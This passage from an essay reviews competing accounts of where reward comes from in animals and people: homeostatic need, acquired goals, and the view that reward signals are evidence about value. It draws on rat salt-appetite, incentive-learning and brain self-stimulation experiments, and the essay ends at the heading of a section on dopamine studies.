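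Animals learn through this pathway which flavours to prefer, but their sensitivity to nutrients is probably inherited, because the brain needs some unlearned sign of nourishment before it can learn which flavours predict nourishment. The finding therefore supports the view that reward learning uses some inherited bodily signals, though it doesn't show that all reward has a bodily source.

### A cue for salt that rats had always hated

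If reward depends on need, a change in the body should be able to make something unpleasant rewarding without any new learning. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) tested this with salt because laboratory rats normally never run short of it.

Researchers showed 12 rats a metal lever that slid out of the wall with a sound, then squirted salt solution into their mouths. The solution was three times as salty as seawater, and the rats found it disgusting. A lever on the opposite side was followed by sugar solution, and another lever was followed by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away whenever the salt lever appeared, and some pressed themselves against the far wall.

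Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of salt deficiency. The next day they presented the levers without any solution. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went up to it, sniffed it and nibbled it, although they had only ever found strong salt disgusting. Their behaviour towards the other levers didn't change, so the drugs hadn't simply made them more active. When their salt levels returned to normal, they lost most of their interest in the lever.

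Cached values can't explain this. All the rats' experience with the lever had given it a negative value, and a temporal-difference learner would have needed to taste the salt again before that value could rise. The rats must have stored the link between the lever and a salty taste separately from how unpleasant the taste had been. When they needed salt, their brains gave that taste a new value. The rule that salt is good for a salt-deprived animal was almost certainly inherited, since no rat had learned it.

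Recordings from dopamine neurons, which respond strongly to unexpected rewards, also support this view. According to *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019), the activity of these neurons fell below its usual level when rats with normal salt levels tasted salt. After salt depletion, the same taste produced larger peaks than sugar did. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) applies the homeostatic model to such responses.

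### Rats that had to taste before they knew

Another line of research seems to contradict the salt experiment. In the late 1980s Anthony Dickinson and G. R. Dawson trained hungry rats to press a lever and pull a chain, one for sugar solution and the other for dry food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty and disconnected both devices. The thirsty rats preferred the action that had earned the solution only if they had previously consumed both the solution and the pellets while thirsty. Dickinson called this process incentive learning, in which an animal has to learn from direct experience what something is worth in a given state of need.

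*Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, 1992) reports the same result when a need is removed. Over six days, 32 rats alternated between being thirsty and having unlimited water. Half tasted a flavoured solution on their thirsty days and half on their sated days. All then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for that solution. Before the final test, in which the lever produced nothing, half of each group drank as much water as they wanted.

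| State when first tasting the solution | State in the test | Presses in the test, as a share of the last training session |
|---|---|---|
| Sated | Sated | 40% |
| Thirsty | Sated | 107% |
| Sated | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |

If behaviour simply followed need, as Hull's theory implied, both sated groups should have pressed less than the thirsty ones. Only the sated rats that had previously tasted the solution while sated did so. Each group had only eight rats, so the exact percentages mean little, but a further experiment with 36 rats supported the same conclusion. Each of those rats had tasted one solution while thirsty and another while sated, and had then learned a separate action to earn each. When the rats were tested sated, they cut back on the action that had earned the solution they had tasted while sated.

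### How both results can be true

In *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, Dayan and Berridge (2014) propose that animals work out value differently in the two kinds of experiment. When a cue such as the salt lever appears, the brain predicts the taste that usually follows and evaluates it against the body's present state. When an animal chooses an action to get something, it relies on its memory of how good that thing was, and this memory doesn't change until the animal tries it again. The reaction to cues may be fairly primitive, since rats without a neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that handles much of its complex processing, still adjust what they have learned about salt when they begin to need it.

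In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Byrnes instead attributes the difference to how close the outcome is. The salt arrived just as the lever withdrew, whereas the rats in the other experiments had to press a lever, walk to a food tray and push open its flap. Inherited circuits may receive detailed forecasts only of what is about to happen, and the animal may judge more distant plans by a general learned sense of how good they are.

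Byrnes's best evidence comes from Balleine's work on hunger. Rats that had learned to press a lever while hungry kept pressing it when full, but they seldom opened the flap to the food. Both are actions, so a simple division between cues and actions doesn't explain the difference. The smell of food near the flap might explain it, although later experiments also found that incentive learning mattered more for distant outcomes than for immediate ones.

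Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that night. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close enough to see the fruit, and when he put some in his mouth he gagged.

Dayan and Berridge consider the question still open. Another possibility is that rats work out the new value when they plan, but are so unsure of it that they follow old habits until they taste the food again. All these explanations are compatible with an inherited rule that makes reward depend on need. They differ in how much use an animal can make of that rule when it plans ahead.

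The results do count against one version of the homeostatic model, in which an animal plans by predicting each outcome and calculating how much it would reduce its present drive. If the rats had planned this way, the sated ones would have stopped pressing straight away. An animal may inherit its reward function without inheriting knowledge of it, and so have to discover some of its rewards by experience. Likewise, a person who tries something and finds that she likes it may have learned about a reward function she already had, so a new want is weak evidence of a new reward.

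### Expected states instead of rewards

Active inference, a theory that grew out of the neuroscientist Karl Friston's work, does not use reward. In this theory, an animal acts to stay in the states it expects to be in. Evolution has confined each species to a narrow range of bodily states, and any state outside that range has high surprise. The surprise of a state H is −ln p(H), where p(H) is the probability of finding an animal of that species in that state.

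Keramati and Gutkin show how closely this matches their own model. If the probability of a state is proportional to e^(−D(H)), surprise equals drive plus a constant. In the worked example, the first drink lowered the drive by 0.93, which moved the animal into a state about 2.5 times as probable. An active inference theorist would say that the animal drank to reach a more expected state and would see no need to add that the drink was rewarding.

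The best-known objection is that an animal seeking to avoid surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Defenders reply that the animal would soon starve, and starvation is a very improbable state for its species. This reply is fair, but it changes what "expect" means. A stranded sailor may be quite sure he will be hungry tomorrow and still want food. To explain this, the theory needs a kind of expectation that doesn't change in response to evidence, which would serve the same function as a setpoint.

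Active inference may still be a useful way to describe how brains combine perception and action, but it leaves open the question of where wants come from. Juechems and Summerfield also had a practical doubt, writing in 2019 that artificial agents designed only to gain information or reduce surprise had not yet produced complex behaviour in changing environments like the natural world.

### Who sets the setpoints?

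The salt experiments leave little doubt that reward varies with need. The reward function itself may still be fixed, since one inherited rule can assign cheese a different reward when a mouse is hungry than when it is full. For food, water and salt, the homeostatic view is therefore best understood as a precise form of nativism.

Hamidi and Deacon object that homeostatic theorists start a regress when they explain reward by setpoints and then rely on evolution to explain the setpoints. The objection is fair if the aim is to explain how agents with goals came to exist at all. It matters less to the question of whether thinking can change what is rewarding, because thinking cannot change setpoints that evolution has fixed.

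Evolution may not fix all of the setpoints, even in the body. Keramati and Gutkin hold them constant in their model, but suggest that letting them shift with experience might explain drug addiction and obesity. Some researchers think that an apparent setpoint, such as the one for body weight, is only the level at which opposing influences balance. If so, a change of diet could move that level without changing anything the animal inherited.

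Many rewards also have no known setpoint. Keramati and Gutkin say their theory doesn't cover social rewards or novelty, and they accept that parents sometimes sacrifice their own bodily stability for their young. The monkeys that worked at puzzles for hours weren't making up any measurable physiological deficit. Theorists could propose a setpoint for curiosity or company, but without an independent way to measure it, they would again be inferring the drive from the behaviour.

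Juechems and Summerfield think it is safe to assume that setpoints for food and water are innate. They propose that people also acquire setpoints for goals such as becoming a lawyer, but they admit that nobody knows how.

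## The view that goals decide what counts as reward

In the goal-based view, an agent's goals determine what it finds rewarding. A goal is a future state that the agent represents and is motivated to bring about. For example, if a person can acquire a setpoint for becoming a lawyer, passing a law exam might be rewarding in itself, much as water is to a thirsty animal. This could be true even if evolution had not prepared people for law exams and passing did not predict food, money or praise.

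### Setpoints for money, status and moral worth

Juechems and Summerfield picture a map on which each person has a present position and a desired one. Some dimensions of the map are bodily, such as hunger and thirst. Others are cognitive setpoints, meaning desired levels of things like financial stability, professional status or moral worth. As in the homeostatic formula, reward is the reduction in distance between the two positions. A student who needs to pass five exams to qualify as a lawyer is rewarded for passing one because she has four left. Some shortfalls, such as thirst and unpaid credit card debt, grow if ignored.

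Juechems and Summerfield think setting a goal also makes decisions easier. A school student who tried to choose the most rewarding career would have to compare an impossibly large number of futures. If she first decides to become a lawyer, she only has to ask whether each step, such as studying instead of seeing friends, brings her closer. But this saves effort only if she can pick a good goal without comparing the same futures.

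People behave as if reaching goals matters to them. They work hard to climb mountains and solve puzzles for no obvious reward except finishing, and they often complete a task even when they know that finishing will leave them worse off. New York taxi drivers tend to go home once they have earned a fixed amount, even on busy days when an extra hour would pay unusually well. This looks like a setpoint for daily income, but it could also be a rule of thumb for earning enough to live on, in which case the rewards behind it might still be inherited.

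Juechems and Summerfield also describe an experiment in which people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants. Their pay depended on the number of the scarcer species, so 2 lions and 6 elephants earned no more than 2 of each. People's choices depended on what was on offer and on which animal they were short of. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead involved in valuation, tracked how far each choice restored the balance, regardless of the total number of animals. The brain can evidently track progress towards a goal set by an experimenter. However, people were paid for balance, so the result doesn't show that progress is rewarding without pay.

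Some pleasures don't fit the model. People buy shoes on impulse, take another bite of dessert when they are full, and stay at parties after they have done their social duty. Juechems and Summerfield accept that liking alone drives some behaviour, whatever a person's setpoints are.

### How a goal changes what people notice, do and enjoy

Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, argue that goals shape all three basic ingredients of reinforcement learning: states, actions and rewards. They imagine two skiers on the same slope, one looking for friends and the other racing in a slalom. The first looks out for people and takes the shortest path to them. The second watches the gates and has to pass through each in the right direction. Finding the friends rewards the first skier, and a fast time rewards the second.

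There is good evidence that goals affect what people and animals notice. In one experiment, monkeys looked at moving coloured dots and judged either their colour or their direction. The same dots produced different activity in the prefrontal cortex depending on the task. In another experiment, people in a brain scanner imagined using objects to anchor a boat or start a fire. Their brain activity reflected how useful each object was for the current goal, rather than simply what the object was.

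Goals also narrow the actions people consider. Volunteers in a computer game chose one of two equally distant targets and planned a route to it. The game then knocked them off course, sometimes to a place nearer the other target. Switching would have been quicker in those cases, but most people stuck with their original choice.

The evidence that goals change rewards is less direct. Marathon runners' satisfaction depends on the time they aimed for, so a four-hour finish might please one runner and disappoint another. Molinaro and Collins also use a scene from Roald Dahl's novel *Matilda*, in which a headmistress forces a boy to eat an entire chocolate cake. He soon feels sick, but when the other children start cheering he finishes it with new energy. The homeostatic view can explain why the cake became disgusting, but not why it appealed to the boy again when he was even fuller.

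Nativists can explain all these cases without any change in the reward function. The boy may have inherited a liking for other children's approval, and one skier may want company while the other wants admiration. A runner who aims for 3 hours 50 minutes probably also expects to come close to it, so a four-hour finish produces a negative prediction error. To rule out such explanations, psychologists need to show that a goal can make a previously neutral event rewarding, which they have tried to do in the laboratory.

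Molinaro and Collins also point out that people devote themselves to sudoku, foot races and many other activities that have little to do with survival. They argue that evolution works too slowly to have provided a separate reward for each. This counts against a long list of inherited rewards, but not against a few general ones, such as a liking for novelty.

Proponents of this view also define reward as a signal that measures how well an agent is doing with respect to its current goal. This makes it true by definition that goals determine rewards, so a dessert eaten on a full stomach must either serve some hidden goal or not count as a reward. The view is more interesting as a claim about the signal that trains behaviour, because that claim could be false.

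### Goals and the division of experience

Standard reinforcement learning starts with a set of states and then attaches rewards to them. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, propose that goals produce the states and rewards together. They took the idea partly from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who thought that people group things by the purposes they serve. Someone who wants a drink of water may treat several different objects as cups because any of them can hold the water.

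In their model, an experience is a sequence of actions and observations, such as turning left in a maze and smelling food. Each way of behaving makes some experiences more likely than others, which gives a probability distribution over experiences. A goal is a ranking of these distributions. Distributions that a goal ranks as equally good form a single *telic state*, from the Greek word for an end or purpose. Learning means changing one's behaviour until the experiences it produces come close to a preferred telic state.

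Suppose there are six routes from your home to a park. If you only want to get to the park, all six belong to one telic state, and you have no reason to distinguish them. If you also want coffee on the way, they split into the routes that pass your favourite café and those that don't. The new goal changes which differences between the routes matter, as well as which routes are better.

This claim goes further than the skiers example, because it would mean that a person's states could not be fully described without mentioning what she wants. It also predicts that, on a task where a rat must visit several places in the right order and at the right intervals to get food, an agent that groups its experiences by goal should learn faster than one guided only by an occasional reward. But the model assumes that the agent already has a detailed representation of its goal. A nativist could accept the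 whole model and add that evolution supplied the original ranking.

### Where goals come from

Molinaro and Collins suggest that people choose goals in much the same way as they choose actions, by estimating their value. Someone might decide to become a doctor for several reasons:

- **Experience.** She has done well in biology, and people tend to return to tasks at which they have succeeded.
- **Planning.** She expects a good salary and the comforts it can buy, although she has never earned one.
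- **Other people.** One of her parents is a doctor. Psychologists call the spread of goals from one person to another *goal contagion*.

Planning of this kind suits nativism, because the salary matters for what it brings. Goal contagion is harder to reconcile with nativism, because a person can pick up a goal without working out what it will do for her. Children do this from an early age. They often copy what an adult is trying to achieve without copying the exact movements, and belonging to a group defined only by T-shirt colour can be enough to make them take up its goals. Children may well inherit a wish to be like the people around them, as a nativist would say, but the group would still determine what they end up wanting.

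A theory of goal choice also has to explain why people don't keep setting themselves trivial goals. If reaching any goal were rewarding, a person could collect endless reward by repeatedly deciding to blink. Molinaro and Collins cite evidence that people prefer goals on which they are making progress. When volunteers can choose among learning tasks, they avoid those that are too easy or impossible, and they move to harder ones as they improve. A preference for progress would explain why people don't pursue goals like blinking. It would also be a source of reward that doesn't depend on any particular goal, and like curiosity it is probably inherited.

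### The dispute over general motives

Psychologists often attribute people's exploration and practice to a need for competence, a basic motive to experience mastery and success. In *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior*, Murayama and Jach (2025) object that this names the tendency without explaining how it arises. They want researchers to look for the mental processes that produce it, and offer as an example reward learning in which information is the reward.

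In their example, a person notices a gap in her knowledge and estimates how rewarding it would be to fill it. If the estimate is high enough, she looks for the missing information. Finding it feels good, which raises the value of similar information, and what she has learned shows her further gaps. A system that worked like this would keep learning as if it needed to feel competent, even though no part of it represented that need. Nativists can use this loop to explain how a fixed reward for information grows into a lasting interest.

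In a commentary on Murayama and Jach, the psychiatrist George Ainslie observes that their proposal is close to behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by its history of reward. Behaviourists such as B. F. Skinner avoided theories about mental processes. Ainslie thinks any behaviourist willing to theorise about them could accept the proposal, because it says the same kind of reward governs both thoughts and actions.

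But Ainslie departs from nativism in suggesting that people can produce much of their reward at will, limited only by their appetite for it. Someone playing solitaire could declare victory at any moment, but she remembers that cheating has always made winning worthless, so she waits until she can win by the rules. Goals would then be a way of rationing reward so that it keeps its force. This could explain why people don't reward themselves for blinking, but the explanation relies heavily on appetite. Murayama and Jach reply that researchers still know little about whether the reward people get from information depends on an appetite.

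Kennon Sheldon and Richard Ryan, who defend general motives, also criticise the proposal, arguing that a gap in knowledge matters only to someone who already wants to know. Few people know how many bricks are in their neighbour's house, for example, and few feel any urge to count them. Sheldon and Ryan also regard high-level goals as real causes, since deciding to become a researcher can organise a person's daily behaviour for years. In their view, the lower-level processes explain how people pursue what they want, but not why they want it.

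Murayama and Jach accept that their example doesn't specify how people notice gaps or which information they find rewarding. They also accept that general motives help predict behaviour, but deny that these motives directly cause it. If a need for competence sent signals down to the processes that control behaviour, they ask, where would those signals come from? In their view, some things feel rewarding because evolution shaped people to feel that way.

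Their criticism targets motives broad enough to cover everything from a baby's exploring to a career in science. They allow that narrower goals, which a person's surroundings bring to mind, may guide behaviour. The goal-based view needs only these narrower goals, such as passing Friday's exam, so the criticism weakens it less than it might seem to.

### If goals set rewards, what sets goals?

The main objection to the goal-based view is that it seems circular. People learn which goals to adopt partly from how rewarding they are. But if an outcome is rewarding only because it serves a goal, people must have had a goal before this learning could begin. Adding a higher goal to choose among the lower ones doesn't help, because something must also choose the higher goal. Juechems and Summerfield admit that their argument becomes circular here, and suspect that the way people set goals is partly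 arbitrary.

One way out is to start from inherited rewards. Rigoli (2021), in *The psychology of ultimate values*, proposes that people inherit basic values, including food, freedom from pain, social esteem and concern for others' suffering. The brain then looks for a general aim that will produce these across many situations. Rigoli imagines Alexander the Great choosing between conquest, philosophy and luxury, and gives the probability that acting on each aim will bring Alexander something innately rewarding:

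| Aim | On the battlefield | In the palace | In the public square | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conquest | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.73 |
| Philosophy | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| Luxury | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.37 |

If Alexander expects to be in each place equally often and starts with no preference among the aims, he should choose conquest. From then on he pursues it for its own sake, even in the palace, where drinking would be more rewarding than rousing the nobles to war. Sticking to one aim gets him a little less reward in the palace, but he doesn't have to work out what is best in every new situation.

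This reply stops the regress by accepting most of what nativists claim. Inherited rewards select the aim. This acquired aim then determines what a person pursues, but in Rigoli's model her mood still depends on inherited rewards. Someone who believes that the purpose of life is to suffer for her sins may therefore pursue that aim with great energy and still feel miserable. However, Rigoli suggests that people may form their ultimate values mainly in childhood and adolescence. If so, an adult could go on pursuing an aim long after it stopped bringing her any innate reward.

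Amir and colleagues try to avoid relying on either inherited aims or an endless series of higher ones. They suggest judging a goal by the telic states it creates, since some features of those states are useful whatever the agent wants. One such feature is that the agent can move from any telic state to any other without changing its behaviour too much. At the start of a chess game, for example, a player can't yet plan a checkmate, so controlling the centre of the board is a more useful goal.

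They illustrate this with a simulated agent that moves along a line for 30 steps and tries to finish near a target on its left or right. The agent can depart only so far from its usual way of moving. When the researchers shifted the right-hand target from 2 to 2.5, the agent could not reach it. They then added an intermediate goal, and once the agent had adjusted its behaviour to reach that goal, it could also reach the target at 2.5.

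This is a good method for finding intermediate goals, but it can't determine what an agent's final goals should be. An agent that didn't care about anything would have a single telic state, and it would be in that state whatever it did. To rule this out, the agent must also want finer distinctions in its goals. Amir and colleagues treat the choice as a trade-off between detail and effort, but something has to determine how much weight each gets, and inheritance is the obvious candidate.

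Molinaro and Collins accept the circle and argue that it may be part of how people learn. If choosing a goal depends on its value, and reaching it raises that value, then today's goals determine today's rewards, which influence tomorrow's goals. There is no contradiction in this. Suppose that reaching any goal a person has adopted gives her a reward of 1, and that she initially values playing chess well at 0.3 and running fast at 0.2. She chooses chess and succeeds. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value of chess rises to 0.65, and after a second success to 0.825. Running stays at 0.2, and she may never discover that it would have rewarded her just as much. Molinaro and Collins think that such loops could explain how people develop particular interests, and also how addiction develops, since a drug boosts reward and so strengthens the goal of getting more of the drug.

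The circle still needs a starting point, but this reply concedes less to nativism than Rigoli's does. A person's first values might be inherited, or they might be accidents of upbringing, because a small difference is enough to determine which way she goes. She almost certainly inherits the machinery that makes reaching a goal rewarding, although Molinaro and Collins say nobody yet knows exactly how it works. A nativist could therefore treat her current goal as part of her state, like hunger, and maintain that her reward function never changes. But this would be nativism in name only, because the events of her life would determine whether she chose chess or running, whereas evolution determines roughly how much water her body needs.

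## The view that reward is evidence about value, not the aim

Nativists and defenders of the goal-based view disagree about where rewards come from, but both usually assume that reward is what a person ultimately seeks. De Font-Reaulx rejects that assumption and thinks it has kept the two sides from settling their dispute.

### The puzzle of reward

In standard reinforcement learning, reward both trains the agent and is what the agent seeks. To train the agent, reward must be simple enough for innate circuits to produce. De Font-Reaulx's "puzzle of reward" is that nothing in people or animals seems able to fill both roles.

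Innate reward signals work well for learning, because sugar, sex and injury set them off reliably and so give the temporal-difference rule the consistent numerical reward it needs. They work much less well as an account of what people ultimately want. If people ultimately sought these signals, science and love would only be ways of setting them off. Philosophers have long made the same objection to psychological hedonism, the doctrine that people ultimately want only their own pleasure. If the signals were the aim, the best possible life might also consist of wireheading, which means producing the reward signal directly, without the events that normally cause it. Yet people treat even mild versions, such as compulsive scrolling on a phone, as a problem, and on reflection they can sometimes stop.

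Acquired goals have the opposite weakness, because a person may reach them too rarely to learn from them. A mathematician may want, for its own sake, to prove Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. But she could work for decades without proving it, and meanwhile her brain has to learn from everyday events such as burning a finger or eating a good lunch. The goal-based view also faces the regress over where the first goals came from.

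Nativists can avoid half of the puzzle by denying that people aim at reward. Evolution might have used reward signals to train parents to care for their children, and the parents might then care about the children themselves. Wireheading is a problem only for nativists who believe that people aim at the signal. Nativists who deny this still have to explain what people do aim at.

### A signal and what it is about

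De Font-Reaulx's answer relies on a comparison with sight. Light from a tree produces a signal in the retina, which the brain uses to estimate how far away the tree is. The estimate is about the tree, not the retina. A hiker who wants to reach the tree would gain nothing from a device that made her retina respond as if she were already there.

On this account, reward signals are evidence about value, much as retinal signals are evidence about distance. Cheese produces a reward signal in the mouse, and the signal raises the mouse's estimate of how good the cheese is. De Font-Reaulx calls the estimated quantity *basic value*. An agent tries to obtain as much basic value as it can over time, rather than as much reward.

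A doctoral dissertation by de Font-Reaulx, *The Pursuit of Value*, compares value to weight. A traveller estimates the weight of her suitcase from the evidence rather than deciding what it is. The mind treats value in the same way, except that estimates of value also move people to act. The comparison helps answer the complaint about science and love. Just as a heavy suitcase isn't a means of getting weight, science needn't be a means to something else for a person who estimates that it has great value.

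Philosophers had already compared wanting with perceiving. McCormack (2023) weighs the theory that desires are beliefs about what one has reason to do against the theory that they are more like perceptions of things as good. De Font-Reaulx instead proposes a separate capacity, "conaception", which updates desires the way perception updates beliefs.

If wants are estimates, reasoning should be able to change them without any new reward signal. In de Font-Reaulx's example, a person wants a doughnut, reads that it contains 600 calories, and wants it less without having tasted anything. But nativists can explain this as a change in her predictions, like the smoker's.

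*We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, a 2024 essay by John Wentworth and David Lorell, puts forward much the same idea with a better example. Someone tries a Mexican dish called escamoles and enjoys it. She then learns that she is eating ant larvae, feels disgusted, and thinks less of the dish. Later she realises that she would feel disgust at any insect in her mouth, however good the food was. Her disgust is therefore weak evidence about this dish, and she partly returns to her first opinion.

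Lorell compares this to finding a wet pavement and then learning that the sprinklers were on, which makes rain a less likely explanation. Statisticians call this *explaining away*. The ordinary temporal-difference rule does not allow for this, because a negative reward lowers an estimate whatever caused it. The diner is an invented example, though, and a nativist could say that she expects her disgust to fade or is proud of being adventurous. An experiment would have to change only people's beliefs about the cause of a reward signal, not their expectations of later rewards.

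### The hidden parameter

The formal version adds one thing to the standard model, a hidden parameter θ that fixes how much basic value each event has. When an agent takes action a in state s and ends up in state s′, it obtains basic value of u_θ(s, a, s′), but it can't observe θ or this amount directly. It receives an observation o, such as a reward signal, whose probability depends on θ. The agent then revises its beliefs by Bayes's rule:

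new belief in θ ∝ P(o | s, a, s′, θ) × old belief in θ

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The agent raises its credence in values of θ that made the observation likely. It then estimates value by averaging over every possible θ, weighted by its credence in each.

Suppose a fruit has a basic value of 1 if it is nourishing and 0 if it isn't, and an animal starts out thinking the two equally likely. Bites of nourishing fruit taste sweet 80% of the time, and bites of fruit that isn't nourishing taste sweet 20% of the time. After one sweet bite the animal should estimate the fruit's value at 0.8, and after a second at 0.94. If it then learned that somebody had soaked the fruit in saccharin, its estimate should fall back to 0.5, because either kind would taste sweet after soaking.

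Few animals could reason like this, but they may not need to. De Font-Reaulx shows that an agent can use the reward signal directly in the ordinary temporal-difference rule and still learn the right values, provided the signal is right on average. If a fruit worth 1 gives a signal of 0.5 half the time and 1.5 the other half, the errors cancel out. The proof also assumes that the agent stores a separate estimate for each state and that the usual conditions for such learning hold, including enough visits to every state and a learning rate that shrinks over time.

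Learning fails when the signal is always wrong in the same direction. Suppose basic value depends on healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar. If a syrup worth −1 always gives a signal of +1, the estimate of its value climbs to +1 and stays there. Only another source of evidence, such as a doctor's advice, could correct it.

It isn't obvious that evolution would produce signals that are right on average. If basic value were anything like fitness, the helpful penalty for thirst in Singh and colleagues' simulation would be a biased signal. In the dissertation, De Font-Reaulx claims more loosely that evolution has plausibly tuned people to interpret such signals in ways that steer them towards what is good for them.

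For a simple learner, the learning rule is the same as in the standard theory, and only the meaning of the reward term r differs. Watching a mouse learn that a tone predicts cheese therefore can't show whether the mouse treats reward as evidence about value or as its aim. The two accounts predict different behaviour when something produces the reward signal without its usual cause.

### Rats that stimulated their own brains

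James Olds found a way to do this by accident in the 1950s, while working at McGill University on a part of the brain involved in sleep. An electrode missed its target in one rat, and the rat kept returning to the corner of the box where Olds had given it a mild current. Thompson (1999), in *James Olds*, quotes Olds's account of what followed. After 24 hours without food, the rat went into a T-shaped maze with food at the end of each arm. It received current halfway down the right arm and stopped there every time, without going on to the food.

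In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, Olds and Milner (1954) reported a more systematic test. They put electrodes in different parts of the brains of 15 rats and gave each rat a lever that switched on the current. Each day the lever worked for three hours and then did nothing for half an hour. They counted the 30-second periods in which the rat pressed the lever at least once. SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation* lists the results. The four rats with electrodes in the septal area, near the front of the brain, pressed the lever in 75–92% of periods with the current on and in only 6–21% with it off. Two rats with electrodes in a relay station for hearing never pressed it while the current was on but pressed it in 21–31% of periods once the current was off, so they were probably avoiding the current.

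Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, recorded much faster pressing in later rats, up to 7,000 presses an hour. One rat kept up more than 2,000 an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Some rats crossed a floor that gave them far more painful shocks than hungry rats would bear for food.

Olds at first wondered whether the current merely caused a compulsion to press, so he trained rats to run a maze with a pedal at the end. Their first run of the day took over 100 seconds on average on the first day but only 12 seconds on the fourth, before they had received any current that day. They must have remembered the way and wanted to get there. *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra* (2013) adds that mice pressed less almost immediately when a lever stopped delivering stimulation, whereas pressing for food fades gradually. When the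 mice could get stimulation only by leaving the lever alone, they soon learned to do that too.

These animals were seeking the stimulation, but that doesn't tell us what it was to them. Rolls, Burton and Mora (1980), in *Neurophysiological analysis of brain stimulation reward*, found that at some sites the current activates neurons that normally respond when a hungry animal sees or tastes food. Olds also found sites where rats pressed more when hungry, and others where pressing depended on male sex hormone. One castrated rat pressed when its hormone level was high and stopped completely when the level was low.

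De Font-Reaulx can say that such a rat has misleading evidence, because its brain receives the signal that food would cause and it knows nothing about electrodes. But a rat that aimed at the signal would press just as hard, and so would one that had no view of its aims and repeated whatever the signal reinforced. The rats' behaviour shows that the signal can control what animals do even when it no longer indicates anything useful, but not that animals want the signal.

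Stein and Ray (1959) gave two rats one lever that raised a brain-stimulation current slightly with each press and another that lowered it. The rats switched between the levers and kept the current within fairly narrow limits for hours, instead of driving it as high as it would go. This may not be evidence against wanting the signal, because the rats may have settled on the level that was most rewarding overall. A stronger current also reaches more of the brain, and Olds found places where the extra spread made rats press less, apparently because it reached areas where stimulation is punishing.

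A better subject would know where the signal comes from. In the fruit example, a button that always produces a sweet taste is like the saccharin. The taste is equally likely whether or not anything nourishing is present, so it doesn't change the agent's estimate. De Font-Reaulx concludes that a rational agent of this kind has no reason to wirehead, because it would only be producing misleading evidence.

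Many people keep taking addictive drugs even though they know the drug itself causes the feeling. Evidentialists can reply that illusions can also persist after people learn about them, as when two equal lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them. Simpler learning systems in the brain might likewise keep responding to the drug's signal as if it were genuine, whatever the person believes. If so, evidentialism describes how people can reflect on their wants, but much of their behaviour still follows the signal, as the standard theory predicts.

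### What is basic value?

An estimate of value has to be an estimate of something. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as whatever quantity regulates motivation in proportion to its size, and denies that this requires real values in the world. For example, if Kurt always tries to do what is most holy, his beliefs about holiness can explain his whole psychology even if nothing is holy.

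Kurt's behaviour is easier to explain than most people's, though, because anyone who knows his religion can predict that he will visit shrines and avoid certain foods. Basic value has no specific content from which to make such predictions. If every want counts as a high estimate of basic value, saying that a person estimated the doughnut's basic value to be high adds nothing to saying that she wanted it. The theory is more informative when it specifies how estimates change. For example, it implies that people who learn that a signal is unreliable should give it less weight, and experiments could show that they don't.

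The comparison with Kurt also covers only part of the theory. Kurt's beliefs can explain his behaviour without being true, but the proof that learning arrives at the right values assumes that right values exist. If they didn't, no signal could be misleading, although a person could still believe that one was.

A comment on Wentworth and Lorell's essay, *reward is the evidence from which we learn about our values*, raises the case of a sadist who enjoys hurting people but disapproves of it and refrains. An evidentialist would say that he treats his pleasure as misleading evidence about value, but this does not explain why he should trust his disapproval over his pleasure. Someone who suspects an optical illusion can check with a ruler, but there is no comparable independent check for basic value. Lorell acknowledged that the essay left open what the "real values" correspond to.

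One way to fill the gap is to identify basic value with whatever helped an animal's ancestors survive and reproduce. Carruthers (2023), who argues that pleasant and unpleasant feelings represent value, means adaptive value of this kind. This would provide a definite standard for judging whether the signals are accurate. But it would also imply that a person who gives up having children to do research is badly mistaken about value, which is hard to believe.

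### A fixed reward under another name?

De Font-Reaulx considers it an advantage that basic value never changes and only the estimates of it do. This may not be new to nativists, who also believe in a fixed target and changing predictions. Standard reinforcement learning is the special case of De Font-Reaulx's model in which the signal reveals basic value exactly. The reward hypothesis, as Bowling and colleagues quote it, concerns a "received scalar signal". De Font-Reaulx drops the requirement that the agent receives the quantity it maximises, but keeps the single number. Goals that no single number can express, such as those of a judge who can't rank justice against mercy, are therefore still as much of a problem.

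Nativists can go further and account for the hidden parameter within their own theory. They already count hunger as part of an animal's state, and they could also count the animal's beliefs about θ. Reward would then be the basic value the agent expects given its beliefs. In the example, the same rule would assign eating the fruit a reward of 0.8 after one sweet bite, 0.94 after two and 0.5 after the news about the saccharin.

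The mathematics allows this, but the result is very different from ordinary nativism. Reward would depend on everything the person believed about sweeteners, insects and her own brain, instead of being a signal that an innate circuit sends when sugar touches the tongue. A current through an electrode would count as reward only if it fooled her. Nativists would also lose the independent evidence they get from finding the circuits.

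Evidentialists also have to assume that some links between signs and value are inherited. Before an animal can learn anything from a sweet taste, its brain has to treat sweetness as a sign of something good, and it can't have learned every such link from earlier signs. A person may later decide that her disgust at insects is misleading, but only by trusting other evidence more, and some of that trust must have been there from the start.

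## What dopamine studies show about a fixed learning signal

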